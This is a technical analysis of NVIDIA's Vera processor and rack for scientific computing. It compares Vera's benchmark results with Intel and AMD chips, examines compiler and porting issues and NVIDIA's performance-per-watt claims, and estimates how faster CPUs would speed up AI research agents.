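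Vera's lead on one processor may shrink when a program runs on many, because a faster processor finishes its calculations sooner but spends just as long communicating over the same network. In the cube example, Vera's sustained memory bandwidth alone would make it 2.4 times as fast as Grace. If both used Horizon's network, that lead would fall to 2.3 times for cubes of 200 cells, 1.9 for cubes of 50 and 1.6 for cubes of 25. The same applies to Vera's lead over x86 processors on memory-bound programs. A full rack may therefore fall short of the single-processor speedup if each processor's share of the problem is small.

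Horizon could soon provide better evidence. TACC opened it to early users on 17 November 2026, the day after NVIDIA announced the rack, and allows jobs on up to 1,024 Vera nodes. Those nodes have 2,048 processors, enough to fill more than ten of NVIDIA's racks. The most useful test would be to run the same simulation on increasing numbers of nodes, with and without SHARP.

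## Speed on scientific programs in outside tests

Outside testers have compared Vera with Intel and AMD processors in servers that hold one or two chips. Vera was the fastest on average, but its lead varied widely by program. It did best on fluid-flow and weather simulations that move a lot of data, while Intel's chip was well ahead on some programs that mostly do arithmetic.

### Scientific applications in the Bristol study

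Moore and colleagues ran six applications that UK researchers often use and reported the results relative to one Grace processor, so a figure of 2 means twice Grace's speed. The table shows every application except GROMACS, for which they compared Vera directly with Intel's chip.

| Program | Test case | Main limit on speed | Vera's speed relative to Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM | Air flowing around a motorcycle | Memory bandwidth | 2.20 |
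| WRF | Weather over the continental United States | Memory bandwidth and arithmetic | 2.07 |
| NAMD | A small virus in water | Several factors | 1.88 |
| CP2K | Atoms in a mineral | Several factors | 1.68 |
| CASTEP | Electrons in a crystal | Matrix multiplication | 1.43 |

Engineers use OpenFOAM, a toolkit for simulating fluids, to study cars, turbines and pipes. It is memory-bound on a single node, and its speedup of 2.20 on Vera is close to the chip's 2.42-fold advantage over Grace in sustained memory bandwidth. The Intel and AMD chips gained less on this program. Intel's Granite Rapids has only 1.23 times Grace's bandwidth, and the AMD Turin chip in Amazon's cloud has less than Grace.

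Vera sped up some parts of the weather model WRF more than others, compared with Grace. The test uses grid columns 12 kilometers apart and runs for 600 time steps. In 57 of those steps, the model also recalculates how sunlight and heat radiation pass through the air. Each of these steps takes about nine times as long as an ordinary step, so together they make up roughly half of the running time. Vera was 2.05 times as fast as Grace on the ordinary steps and 1.78 times as fast on the radiation steps, which depend more on arithmetic. The 1.78 figure is close to the 1.83-fold increase in peak arithmetic per cycle from Grace to Vera. The overall gain should therefore be slightly smaller for a group that recalculates radiation more often.

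Even the ordinary WRF steps don't depend on memory alone. Granite Rapids ran them 1.77 times as fast as Grace, much more than expected from its bandwidth. Overall, Vera was 1.91 times as fast as Grace with one thread per core and 2.07 times as fast with two.

NAMD simulates the motion of large molecules. The researchers credit its 1.88x speedup to Vera's memory bandwidth and to general improvements in the chip. The general improvements probably matter more, because molecular dynamics does much of its work on data already in the caches. The speedup is also closer to the increase in peak arithmetic speed than to the increase in bandwidth.

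For CP2K, the test follows 28,000 atoms of fayalite, an iron mineral, for 1,000 steps. It saves the atoms' positions and velocities at every step, and writing this output took 62% of the running time. Moore and colleagues therefore timed only the force calculation, which is a fairer test of the processor. A run with the original settings would benefit much less. If the output took 62% of the time on Grace and got no faster on Vera, the whole run would be only about 1.18 times as fast on Vera.

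Vera calculated the forces in CP2K 1.31 times as fast as Granite Rapids and 1.63 times as fast as Turin, even though both x86 chips have wider vector units. This suggests that the routine makes little use of those units. GROMACS also simulates molecular motion, but its code is heavily optimized for vector units, and Granite Rapids was easily the fastest at running it. A group choosing a processor for molecular dynamics would therefore need to test the program it uses.

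### Results on smaller programs

The researchers also used four miniapps, short programs that imitate the most time-consuming part of a larger one. Miniapps are easier to analyze than full applications because they have fewer routines and need few outside libraries. Vera was fastest on three of the four and averaged 2.41 times Grace's speed.

Vera's biggest gain over Grace was on CloverLeaf, which simulates a compressible gas on a two-dimensional grid. CloverLeaf ran 2.76 times as fast, somewhat more than the increase in memory bandwidth can explain. Vera was also faster on TeaLeaf, the heat-flow program, and Neutral, the neutron simulation that gained a lot from a second thread.

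CloverLeaf and TeaLeaf came close to their top speed on Vera well before all 88 cores were active, because a fraction of the cores can use most of the memory bandwidth. Customers running memory-bound commercial simulation packages that are licensed by the core could therefore save money by licensing fewer cores on Vera, with little loss of speed.

On the NAS benchmarks, Vera averaged 2.13 times Grace's speed. It also won on EP, the random-number test, but that result is weak evidence of the chips' relative speed. EP should keep any processor busy, and the x86 chips' wide vectors ought to help them. But Turin's cores were busy only 61% of the time and Granite Rapids' 53%, compared with 99% for Vera's. Moore and colleagues found normal clock speeds and couldn't explain the idle time, which may have been caused by the rented machines or their software.

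### Programs that ran faster on Intel and AMD

Vera lost by the widest margin on miniBUDE, the fourth miniapp, which estimates how well a drug molecule fits a protein. Turin ran it 2.38 times as fast as Vera. The program tries 65,536 positions of the drug molecule and adds up the interactions between the atoms in each one. The nearest cache handles more than 99.9% of its data requests, so Vera's fast main memory doesn't help.

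Most of this gap comes from Vera's narrower vectors, which made each core issue 3.91 times as many instructions as a Turin core. Vera completed 4.32 instructions per cycle, 1.81 times Turin's rate, but each Vera core still needed about 2.16 times as many cycles (3.91 / 1.81). The remaining 10% or so probably comes from Turin's higher clock speed.

Turin's peak is only 1.45 times Vera's at the same clock speed, so Vera lost by more on miniBUDE than the peak figures would imply. Those figures count only the units that can both multiply and add. Each Zen 5 core also has two 512-bit units that only add, which may have helped Turin.

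On GROMACS, Granite Rapids was 1.65 times as fast as Vera. The program spent most of its running time in inner loops, which its developers have written separately for each family of vector instructions. In single precision, a 512-bit x86 instruction handles 16 numbers, compared with four for an instruction on Vera. Vera's average over the six applications implies that it ran GROMACS about twice as fast as Grace, NVIDIA's previous Arm chip, which was even further behind Granite Rapids.

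CASTEP calculates a material's properties from the behavior of its electrons. It spends much of its time in zgemm, a library routine that multiplies matrices of complex numbers. Intel's Granite Rapids ran CASTEP 2.34 times as fast as Grace, AMD's Turin 1.63 times and Vera 1.43 times. Granite Rapids was therefore about 1.64 times as fast as Vera, and Turin about 1.14 times.

Moore and colleagues suspect that the mathematical libraries contributed to two CASTEP results that the hardware doesn't fully explain. With one thread per core, Vera was only 1.25 times as fast as Grace, although its cores can together do 1.83 times as much arithmetic per cycle. CASTEP consists largely of matrix multiplication, so the speedup should be closer to 1.83. Turin has the same peak arithmetic per cycle as Granite Rapids but was 30% slower.

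Averaged over all six applications, Vera was 1.89 times as fast as Grace, and Granite Rapids was 1.72 times as fast as Grace. These are geometric means (the sixth root of the product of the six speedups), so doubling the speed of one program cancels out halving the speed of another. On average, Vera was only 10% faster than Intel's Granite Rapids, but no group of users is likely to see that difference. Vera averaged about 1.5 times the speed of Granite Rapids on four of the programs, while Granite Rapids was more than 1.6 times as fast as Vera on the other two, GROMACS and CASTEP. A center where half the work is GROMACS would get a very different average from one that mainly runs weather models.

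Moore and colleagues reply that many programs of this kind, including GROMACS and CASTEP, have GPU versions with much higher arithmetic speed. NVIDIA lists GROMACS among its accelerated programs. In a test by NVIDIA, eight H200 GPUs finished an airflow simulation with the program Fun3D in 54 seconds, compared with 2,011 seconds for a server with two older AMD processors.

The reply is convincing for a laboratory that has enough GPUs and whose simulations work in the GPU version, but it doesn't help a group that has only CPU time. It also weakens NVIDIA's case for using the rack for molecular dynamics, because GROMACS and NAMD, two of the field's most popular programs, both run on GPUs. Weather and fluid-flow users with old CPU code have a better reason to buy the rack.

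### Tests of complete servers

Phoronix tested a server with two Vera processors in October 2026, using HPC programs that included OpenFOAM and WRF. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reports that Vera had the highest geometric mean, ahead of two AMD configurations and one from Intel, each with two processors.

AMD's EPYC 9575F and EPYC 9755 are both Turin chips. The 9575F has 64 cores with a high clock speed, and the 9755 has 128 slower ones. Intel's Xeon 6980P is a 128-core Granite Rapids chip. The next table gives the clock speeds that Phoronix recorded and the peak figures calculated from each server's cores and memory.

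| Two-processor server | Cores | Highest clock speed, GHz | Peak memory bandwidth, GB/s | Peak FLOPs per cycle, all cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera | 176 | 3.2–3.3 | 2,458 | 4,224 |
| AMD EPYC 9575F | 128 | 5.0 | 1,229 | 4,096 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 256 | 4.3 | 1,229 | 8,192 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 256 | 3.9 | 1,690 | 8,192 |

Vera had the lowest clock speed of the four and about half the peak arithmetic per cycle of the two 256-core servers. It could come first only if most of the tests left much of those servers' arithmetic capacity unused. According to ServerNews, Vera did especially well on programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth, which agrees with the Bristol results.

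Comparing AMD's two configurations with each other is also useful, because they have the same memory but one has twice as many cores. If a program runs at nearly the same speed on both, the extra cores help it little, and faster memory may help more. A center that already owns Turin servers could make the same comparison with its own programs before buying Vera.

TweakPC's *NVIDIA* reports that Vera's ranking on OpenFOAM depended on the data set, with Vera beating the Xeon and in some cases the EPYC processors too. AMD also won some of the other tests. Cache size is one likely reason for the mixed OpenFOAM results. Each EPYC 9755 has 512 MB of third-level cache, about three times as much as a Vera, so it can keep more of a small simulation close to the cores. A large simulation has to stream most of its data from main memory, where Vera has the advantage.

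Phoronix had also tested Vera earlier in the year, on a more general set of programs. HotHardware calls those tests the first independent benchmarks of the chip and gives Vera an average lead of about 11% over the EPYC 9575F and 55% over the Xeon 6980P. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* points out that NVIDIA selected the tests and that Phoronix ran them at NVIDIA's headquarters. The measurements may be accurate, but NVIDIA had an incentive to choose programs that suit its chip. The October review is a better guide for scientists because it concentrates on scientific programs.

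At the end of October, Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* compared Vera with Granite Rapids and Turin on a much wider range of work. Besides HPC, the tests covered Python, databases, data compression, encryption, compiling and video encoding. The review found that Vera led in Python and had more memory bandwidth than any rival. A traditional simulation spends nearly all its time in compiled Fortran or C++, so Python speed matters more for the scripts that prepare its input and analyze its output.

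### Why the results differ

Vera's lead over x86 chips varies between these tests partly because they used different x86 chips and memory. At Bristol, Vera sustained 3.3 times the memory bandwidth of the Turin chip and almost twice that of Granite Rapids. In Phoronix's October test, Vera's peak bandwidth was twice that of the AMD servers and 1.45 times that of the Intel server, which had fast MRDIMM modules, so Vera's lead on memory-bound programs should be smaller in that test. Phoronix's results are more relevant to a buyer considering a well-equipped x86 server than the Bristol comparison with Amazon's chips.

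The choice of programs can matter even more. Vera's average lead over Intel was 10% at Bristol but 55% in Phoronix's first round, even though Phoronix used an Intel chip with 128 cores instead of 96. The Bristol average includes GROMACS and CASTEP, which run especially well on Intel's chip, while NVIDIA chose the programs for Phoronix's first round. Many general-purpose programs also don't use 128 cores efficiently, which favors a chip with fewer, faster cores.

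Another difference is the number of processors per server. Moore and colleagues measured one socket, so all the cores shared one memory. A two-socket server has twice as many cores and twice the memory bandwidth, but some of a program's data has to cross the link between the sockets. A program that divides its work well can run nearly twice as fast, but one that constantly exchanges data between cores in different sockets gains less. How processors rank on that kind of program may therefore depend on the link as well as the processor.

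Phoronix's server is probably the closer match to a node in NVIDIA's rack, if the rack uses the same two-processor nodes as the earlier model. The Bristol results are more useful for explaining why a program is fast or slow, because the researchers counted instructions, cache misses and idle cycles. A buyer could use the Bristol study to predict which of its own programs will suit Vera, then check the prediction on a two-processor server.

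### Compilers and libraries

Moore and colleagues used the same compiler, GCC, on all four chips, but each chip needs its own settings. For Vera, they told GCC to generate code for the Olympus core, which lets it use all of the core's instructions and order them to suit the core's timings. A program compiled for Arm processors in general would also run on Vera, but it might not use newer instructions, including SVE.

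The settings for Intel's chip were less suitable. Spack, the tool the researchers used to build the applications, didn't recognize Granite Rapids and treated it as Sapphire Rapids, an older Intel chip. miniBUDE might also run much faster on Granite Rapids with a GCC option that lets it use the chip's full vector width. The Bristol comparison therefore shows roughly what a user gets from a standard build, and any of the chips could perform better with more tuning.

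The choice of libraries can affect speed as much as the compiler does. Many scientific programs use BLAS, a standard set of linear algebra routines, for matrix multiplication. Several organizations publish their own versions of BLAS with the same routine names and inputs, so a user can usually switch versions without editing the program. Moore and colleagues used OpenBLAS, a free version, on all four processors.

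A fast matrix routine cuts the matrices into blocks that fit in the caches, then works on small tiles whose running totals stay in the core's registers. The best tile size depends on the number of registers, the width of the vectors and how many multiply-adds the core can start at once. A routine written for Grace's four vector units may supply too few independent calculations for Vera's six. The two extra units would then sit idle much of the time, which could explain why CASTEP gained so little.

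Moore and colleagues expect the chip makers' own versions of BLAS to speed up CASTEP, and call their Vera results conservative for programs that rely on BLAS or Fourier transforms. The effect on the ranking is unclear because Intel and AMD users would switch to better libraries too.

### NEON and SVE

Programmers writing for Arm chips also have to choose between two sets of vector instructions. NEON, the older set, always uses 128-bit vectors. SVE (Scalable Vector Extension) lets chips use different widths, from 128 to 2,048 bits. An SVE program can read the processor's width and adjust its loops, so the same compiled program can run on chips with different vector widths.

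SVE also has masks, which switch individual positions in a vector on or off. If a loop has ten double-precision numbers left and each vector holds four, the program can process two full vectors, then use a mask to process the last two numbers. With NEON, programmers usually write separate code for these leftovers. Masks also help with conditions inside loops, such as when a calculation applies only to grid columns that contain rain.

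SVE and NEON both use 128-bit vectors on Vera, so SVE has no advantage in width. Moore and colleagues found that GROMACS ran faster with NEON, which the program's documentation also recommends. GROMACS's developers have already arranged its data to suit fixed-width vectors, so the program has less need for SVE's masks. A program that relies on the compiler to vectorize irregular loops might do better with SVE. The only reliable way to choose is to build and time both versions, and switching between them in GROMACS takes one build setting.

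### NVIDIA's claim of 39% from tuning

Shilov reported that NVIDIA claimed at SC26 that tuning brings gains of up to 39%. That figure is a best case, and most programs probably gain less.

Programs limited only by memory bandwidth have the least to gain from tuning. Vera already sustains 88.6% of its peak bandwidth on the STREAM triad, so even perfect tuning couldn't make the triad more than 13% faster. A real simulation could gain more if programmers reduced the amount of data it moves. Apart from that, the largest gains probably come from programs that use the vector units or caches badly.

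Even if Vera ran 39% faster on GROMACS and CASTEP, the two Bristol applications where it was slower, Granite Rapids would still be nearly 20% faster on each, without any tuning of the Intel versions. Vera's actual gain could be smaller because the researchers had already compiled for Olympus and chosen the better instruction set for GROMACS. CASTEP has more room for improvement because they used a general-purpose library for it.

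Users can do some tuning without changing a program's code, such as compiling it for Olympus, using NVIDIA's mathematical libraries, comparing one and two threads per core, and trying larger memory pages. Rewriting loops to keep all six vector units busy takes much longer. A center might do that for one program that uses a tenth of its computing time, but probably not for hundreds of small programs by individual students.

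### Moving a program from x86 to Arm

A group moving from Intel or AMD to Vera first has to check whether it has the source code for every program it runs. If it has the source code for a program, it can compile that program for Arm. If a company supplied only an x86 version, the group needs an Arm version from that company. One missing commercial package can hold up an entire workflow, even if the main simulation already runs on Vera.

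Other people have done most of this work for well-known scientific programs. Moore and colleagues estimate that building their six applications and all the libraries takes about four hours per machine with their published scripts. They had to add Vera to Spack's list of processors, but they also had to correct the entry for AMD's chip. Moving from Grace is even easier because Vera supports a newer version of the same Arm instruction set. Programs compiled for Grace should normally run on Vera without changes, though recompiling may make them faster.

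A less common program may need more changes. Its build files may contain options that only an x86 compiler accepts, or require Intel's math library, which doesn't run on Arm. Both are usually simple to replace. Code that calls x86 vector instructions directly takes more work, because each call needs an Arm equivalent. Free translation libraries can supply many of these equivalents, but one 512-bit instruction becomes at least four 128-bit ones on Vera, so programmers may have to reorganize loops to get good speed.

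Some errors appear only after the program compiles. For example, one thread might write a result and then set a flag to signal that the result is ready for another thread. An x86 processor makes the two writes visible to other cores in that order, but an Arm processor may make the flag visible first, so the second thread could read an old result. Correct programs prevent this with synchronization instructions, but a program that lacks them can work for years on x86 and then fail occasionally on Arm. Simulations that leave communication to MPI or OpenMP, the standard system for running loops on several threads, seldom have this problem because these handle the synchronization.

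Number formats can cause smaller problems. In C, an ordinary "char", a one-byte integer, can usually hold negative values on x86 Linux but not on Arm Linux, so a program that stores −1 in one as a marker may read back 255 on Arm. Both kinds of chip use the same formats for standard single- and double-precision numbers and the same byte order, so most data files don't need conversion. An exception is the "long double" type, which is an 80-bit format on x86 Linux and a 128-bit format on Arm Linux, where software usually has to do the arithmetic much more slowly.

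The results may also differ in their last digits, even when the program is correct. A compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, and it may choose differently for each processor. A new mathematical library can also add numbers in a different order. For a short calculation, the group can check that the differences stay within a small tolerance. A long weather or climate run needs the same kind of statistical tests that a move to a GPU requires. These tests may take longer than the compiling, especially if regulators or other research groups rely on the old results.

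## NVIDIA's claim of 2.4 times the performance per watt

NVIDIA says Vera runs simulations faster than x86 processors while drawing less power. According to the November announcement, Vera delivered 1.9 times the performance and 2.4 times the performance per watt in NVIDIA's own tests. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the tests used OpenFOAM, the fluid-flow toolkit, but describes the competition only as "existing solutions". The announcement's subheading gives a rounder figure of twice the energy efficiency of x86 CPUs.

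The claim is about Vera processors, so it doesn't show how efficient a full rack is. To apply it, a computing center needs to know which x86 chip NVIDIA used in the comparison, how big the simulation was and which parts of the machine the power figures include.

### From performance per watt to energy

Performance per watt is speed divided by power, so the two ratios together give Vera's power relative to the x86 system's:

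1.9 / 2.4 = 0.79

Vera therefore drew about 79% as much power, or somewhere between 76% and 83% once rounding is taken into account.

A simulation that takes 100 hours on an x86 server drawing 1 kilowatt would use 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Vera would finish it in about 53 hours at 790 watts, using about 42 kWh. Most of the saving comes from the shorter run, since Vera would use only about 53 kWh even if it drew as much power as the x86 server.

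Each processor saves a modest amount of money on electricity. A Vera running at 450 watts all year uses about 3,900 kWh, and the same work would take about 9,500 kWh on the x86 system. At 15 cents per kWh, the difference is roughly $830 a year before cooling. If the true ratio were 1.5, it would be about $300. A higher purchase price could easily cancel out a saving of that size, especially with memory so expensive.

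The ratio matters more to a center that can't get more electricity. With 100 kilowatts available, it could run 100 of the x86 servers in the example or 126 Vera servers, and the Vera servers would do 2.4 times as much work in total.

### Where the power is measured

Power is easiest to measure inside the processor, which has sensors that software can read. These readings often leave out the memory modules. A meter at the wall also counts the memory, fans, drives and losses in the power supply. A rack measurement adds the network switches, and the building's electricity bill adds the cooling.

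The table below shows how the ratio could change depending on where power is measured, assuming that NVIDIA's 2.4 covers only the processors in a two-processor server. The calculation adds 200 watts for the x86 server's memory and 100 watts for the Vera server's. For each server, it also adds 300 watts for other parts and 100 watts for a share of the network.

| What the measurement includes | x86 server, watts | Vera server, watts | Vera's performance per watt relative to x86 |
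|---|---|---|---|
| Two processors | 1,000 | 792 | 2.40 |
| Processors and memory | 1,200 | 892 | 2.56 |
| Whole server | 1,500 | 1,192 | 2.39 |
| Server and network | 1,600 | 1,292 | 2.35 |

Including memory raises the ratio because Vera's LPDDR5X uses less power than DDR5. Adding the same overhead to both servers then lowers it, since overhead is a larger share of the Vera server's power. More overhead would bring the ratio closer to 1.9 but never below it, because Vera finishes in 53% of the other server's time, so its fans and switches run for only that long. If NVIDIA's 2.4 already includes memory, the whole-server ratio in this example would be 2.28.

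Figures for the power used by Vera's memory also differ. NVIDIA gave less than 30 watts in a blog post and 30 to 40 watts elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports a rating of 50 watts for the memory, in addition to 450 watts for the processor. The 50-watt figure may be an upper limit, and the others may describe typical use.

Cooling changes the ratio only if it adds a different percentage to each system's power use. If it adds 30% for an air-cooled x86 server and 5% for a liquid-cooled Vera server, the last figure in the table rises to 2.9. The extra gain would come from the liquid cooling, which an x86 server could also use.

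A simulation that uses many nodes may gain less from Vera, since faster processors don't shorten the time messages take to travel between nodes. If Vera were 1.5 times as fast as the x86 system instead of 1.9 times, and its relative power stayed the same, its performance per watt would be 1.9 times that of the x86 system instead of 2.4 times.

### Does 2.4 seem plausible?

A purely memory-bound program runs at a speed proportional to memory bandwidth, so bandwidth per watt gives a rough check on NVIDIA's claim. The next table divides each processor's peak bandwidth by its rated power plus memory power. AMD and Intel both rate their processors in the table at 500 watts. Memory adds 50 watts for Vera, 100 for AMD's DDR5 and 200 for Intel's faster MRDIMMs. The last two figures are based on NVIDIA's estimates.

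| Processor | Peak bandwidth, GB/s | Power with memory, watts | GB/s per watt | Vera's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera | 1,229 | 500 | 2.46 | |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 614 | 600 | 1.02 | 2.4 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 845 | 700 | 1.21 | 2.0 |

Vera's advantage over the AMD chip matches NVIDIA's claim of 2.4. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the figure is believable for a large, memory-bound simulation. Vera also has twice the peak bandwidth of the EPYC 9755, which is close to the claimed speedup of 1.9. It has only 1.45 times the peak bandwidth of the Xeon, so bandwidth alone would not explain a speedup of 1.9 over that chip.

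Problem size could change the result considerably. A smaller OpenFOAM case may fit mostly in the EPYC 9755's larger cache. In Phoronix's October tests, Vera beat the EPYC processors on only some of the data sets.

The software build probably matters less for OpenFOAM, because even perfect tuning could speed up the STREAM triad by only about 13%. If NVIDIA had gained that full 13% by tuning OpenFOAM only for Vera, the ratio without tuning would still be about 2.1.

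Power limits could matter more. Operators can lower Vera's limit, and a memory-bound program may lose little speed because the cores spend much of their time waiting for data. If cutting the limit from 450 to 300 watts made a program 10% slower, its performance per watt would rise by 35%. Operators can lower the limits on many x86 chips too, so a fair test would use the most efficient setting for each chip.

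NVIDIA's efficiency figures vary with the work and the competing chip. When it launched Vera in March, NVIDIA claimed twice the efficiency of traditional rack-scale CPUs. In *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Coutand (2026) compares chips for a 100-megawatt data center and says Vera supports 1.6 times as many AI agents per watt as the fastest x86 CPU. Coutand also says agents run twice as fast on Vera as on the most energy-efficient x86 CPU, but calls Vera's efficiency "leading" without giving a ratio. Vera's efficiency lead over that chip is probably smaller than its lead over the fastest one.

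Criticism of NVIDIA's August white paper on Vera gives some reason to check the conditions behind the company's comparisons. In *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, Cozma and Lam (2026) criticize the white paper for using undefined ratios and for basing a claimed 1.8-fold speedup in reinforcement learning on an unlabeled diagram. They think the chip is very good and doesn't need such marketing. Their criticism predates the OpenFOAM claim, so it doesn't show that the 2.4 figure is wrong.

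Part of Vera's lead over Turin probably also comes from its later release. Turin dates from 2024, as ServeTheHome notes, and newer chips usually do more work per watt.

### Power measurements by outside testers

Phoronix's October test of two-processor servers is the main outside evidence on Vera's power use. ServerNews reports that two Vera processors averaged 842 watts across the HPC programs and peaked at 1,044. The table shows how the other servers compared.

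| Two-processor server | Average processor power | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera | 842 watts | 16 × 96 GB LPDDR5X |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | Similar to Vera | 24 × 64 GB DDR5 |
| AMD EPYC 9575F | Slightly more than Vera | 24 × 64 GB DDR5 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | Highest of the four, close to 1,000 watts | 24 × 64 GB MRDIMM |

The four servers each had 1,536 GB of memory. Vera was also the fastest on average, so it probably had the best overall performance per watt. This supports NVIDIA's general claim that Vera is efficient on scientific programs.

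The test doesn't confirm the figure of 2.4, however. The EPYC 9755 pair drew about as much power as the Vera pair, so by these readings Vera would have to be about 2.4 times as fast to be 2.4 times as efficient. Vera is very unlikely to have been that efficient on the OpenFOAM data sets where it failed to beat AMD, although its power draw on OpenFOAM alone may have differed from the average. Vera used about 84% as much power as the Xeon, so a speedup of 1.9 would make it about 2.3 times as efficient.

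The power readings may also cover different parts of each server. Vera's peak of 1,044 watts is well above the 900-watt rating of its two processors and slightly above the 1,000-watt rating of the processors and memory together. Vera's sensor may therefore include memory, though a brief spike above the processor limit could also explain the peak. If only Vera's reading includes memory, adding about 200 watts for the EPYC server's DDR5 would put Vera's power at 81% of the EPYC server's. A speedup of 1.9 would then give 2.35 times the performance per watt, close to NVIDIA's claim of 2.4. Measuring both servers with a wall meter would avoid this problem.

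Phoronix's earlier tests can't be used to check NVIDIA's claim. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* reports that Phoronix wasn't permitted to test performance per watt on the pre-production chip. The October comparison by Tom's Hardware has no section on power.

DKRZ, the German climate computing center, has selected Vera for a future supercomputer. 24/7 Wall St. treats the order as confirmation of the efficiency claim in a production setting, but the order suggests only that DKRZ found the chip attractive. Measurements from the finished machine would be much stronger evidence.

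### Compute-bound programs

The OpenFOAM ratio doesn't apply to programs limited by arithmetic. On a memory-bound program, an x86 chip's wide vector units wait for data much of the time while the chip continues to draw power. A compute-bound program keeps those units busy. The wide units also save some energy on control, because the core fetches and decodes fewer instructions than Vera does for the same work.

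If Vera always drew 79% of an x86 chip's power, it would save energy on any program it ran more than 79% as fast. The next table combines that assumption with speeds from Moore and colleagues. It is only a rough guide, because power varies by program and NVIDIA may have used a different x86 chip than they did.

| Program | Compared with | Vera's relative speed | Vera's relative energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
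| CP2K, force calculation | Granite Rapids | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| WRF, ordinary time steps | Granite Rapids | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| GROMACS | Granite Rapids | 0.61 | 1.31 |
| CASTEP | Granite Rapids | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| miniBUDE | Turin | 0.42 | 1.88 |

A group that mostly runs GROMACS could therefore use about 30% more electricity on Vera than on x86, even though Vera draws less power at any moment. For a mixed workload, the difference depends on how much energy each program uses. If half of a center's x86 electricity went to programs like NVIDIA's OpenFOAM test and half to GROMACS, Vera would use about 14% less in total, compared with 58% less for OpenFOAM alone.

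Processors can rank differently on business software. In AMD's comparison using a server-side Java benchmark, the 84-core EPYC 8635P completed 24,408 operations per watt, compared with 13,218 for a pair of NVIDIA's older Grace processors. AMD chose the test and a chip designed for low power, and Vera should do better than Grace. Still, Grace uses low-power memory, as Vera does, so low-power memory alone doesn't make a processor efficient on every program.

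### GPUs

For simulations that already run well on GPUs, a GPU machine probably uses less energy than Vera. NVIDIA's H200 GPU has 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a 700-watt power limit that includes its memory. That is 6.9 GB/s per watt, 2.8 times Vera's figure. The gap is smaller for whole servers. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, which works out to 3.8 GB/s per watt, roughly twice what a Vera server would get if its overhead were 300 watts.

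NVIDIA's airflow test with Fun3D allows a rough estimate of energy use for a real program. Eight H200 GPUs finished the test in 54 seconds, and two older AMD processors took 2,011 seconds. If the GPU server drew 10 kilowatts and the AMD server 1 kilowatt, the GPUs used 0.15 kWh and the CPUs 0.56 kWh. A Vera server 2.4 times as efficient as the AMD server would use 0.23 kWh, about 50% more than the GPUs. Vera's advantage over such old processors might be larger than 2.4 times, but the H200 is also two generations behind Rubin, NVIDIA's current GPU. In June, NVIDIA announced Rubin systems for scientific computing with up to 144 GPUs per rack.

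The advantage can disappear when only part of a program runs on GPUs. Suppose a program runs for 100 minutes on a 1-kilowatt CPU server, and a team moves half of the work to eight GPUs that run it ten times as fast. The new run takes 55 minutes. The GPUs are idle for 50 of those minutes, drawing perhaps 100 watts each, and draw 700 watts each for the other 5. If the CPUs and the rest of the server keep drawing 1 kilowatt throughout, the run uses about 2.05 kWh, 23% more than the 1.67 kWh used on the CPU server. Although the program finishes sooner, an efficient CPU may be the better choice until the team can move most of the remaining work.

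## What AI research agents need from CPUs

NVIDIA also wants to sell the rack for "agentic science", which it described in a blog post on the day it announced the rack (NVIDIA, 2026). A researcher states a hypothesis in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the tasks, choose and run simulations, evaluate the results and correct themselves over many rounds. How much a faster CPU helps depends on how long the agents wait for simulations and how long they wait for their own language models.

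### One cycle of an agent's work

An agent looking for a wing shape with less drag might test one shape per cycle with a fluid-flow program that has no GPU version.

| Step | Runs mainly on |
|---|---|
| The language model proposes a shape | GPU |
| The model writes or edits the input files and code | GPU |
| The computer compiles any new code and builds the grid | CPU |
| The simulation runs | CPU |
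| A script extracts the drag from the output | CPU |
| The model reads the result and decides what to try next | GPU |

NVIDIA points out that many of these steps have to happen in order, because the model can't use a program's result until the program has finished. The time spent running the simulation therefore adds to the time spent running the model.

If an agent's model takes 20 seconds per cycle and the CPU simulation takes 60, a cycle lasts 80 seconds. A CPU that is 1.9 times as fast cuts the simulation to about 32 seconds and the cycle to about 52, so the agent works 1.55 times as fast. If the model instead takes 60 seconds and the simulation 20, the same CPU cuts the cycle only to about 71 seconds, and the agent works 1.13 times as fast. In that case, even an infinitely fast CPU would make the agent only 1.33 times as fast, while a model twice as fast would make it 1.6 times as fast.

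The factor of 1.9 is NVIDIA's own result for OpenFOAM. Moore and colleagues measured an average lead of 10% for Vera over Intel's Granite Rapids, which would shorten the 80-second cycle only to about 75 seconds. If the agent ran GROMACS, which is faster on the Intel chip, moving to Vera would lengthen the cycle to about 119 seconds.

Jobs on shared supercomputers usually wait in a queue, which adds another delay. If each simulation waits ten minutes to start, the cycle takes 680 seconds and the faster CPU saves only 4% of that time. A center that wants to run agents may need to reserve some nodes for them.

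### How agents spend their time

*QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that comes close to NVIDIA's idea of agentic science. The agent looks for phases of matter in models of many interacting quantum particles, running up to eight simulations at a time on CPUs. The researchers timed it with several language models, including a Qwen model on local GPUs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna in the cloud.

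*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that uses a CPU program to compute the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. The figures below come from the paper's tests on a machine with a Grace CPU and an H200 GPU.

Other researchers have timed agents on more ordinary work. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) covers Anthropic's Claude Code software, run with two open models on programming, data analysis and general assistant tasks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) covers coding agents on 144 tasks. The last column of the table shows how much faster each agent would work if its tools, including simulations, ran 1.9 times as fast.

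| Agent | Time in the model | Time in tools | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics agent with Qwen | 61% | 38% | 1.22 |
| Physics agent with GPT-5.6-luna | 29% | 70% | 1.50 |
| ChemCrow, heavy molecules | At most 12% | 88% | 1.71 |
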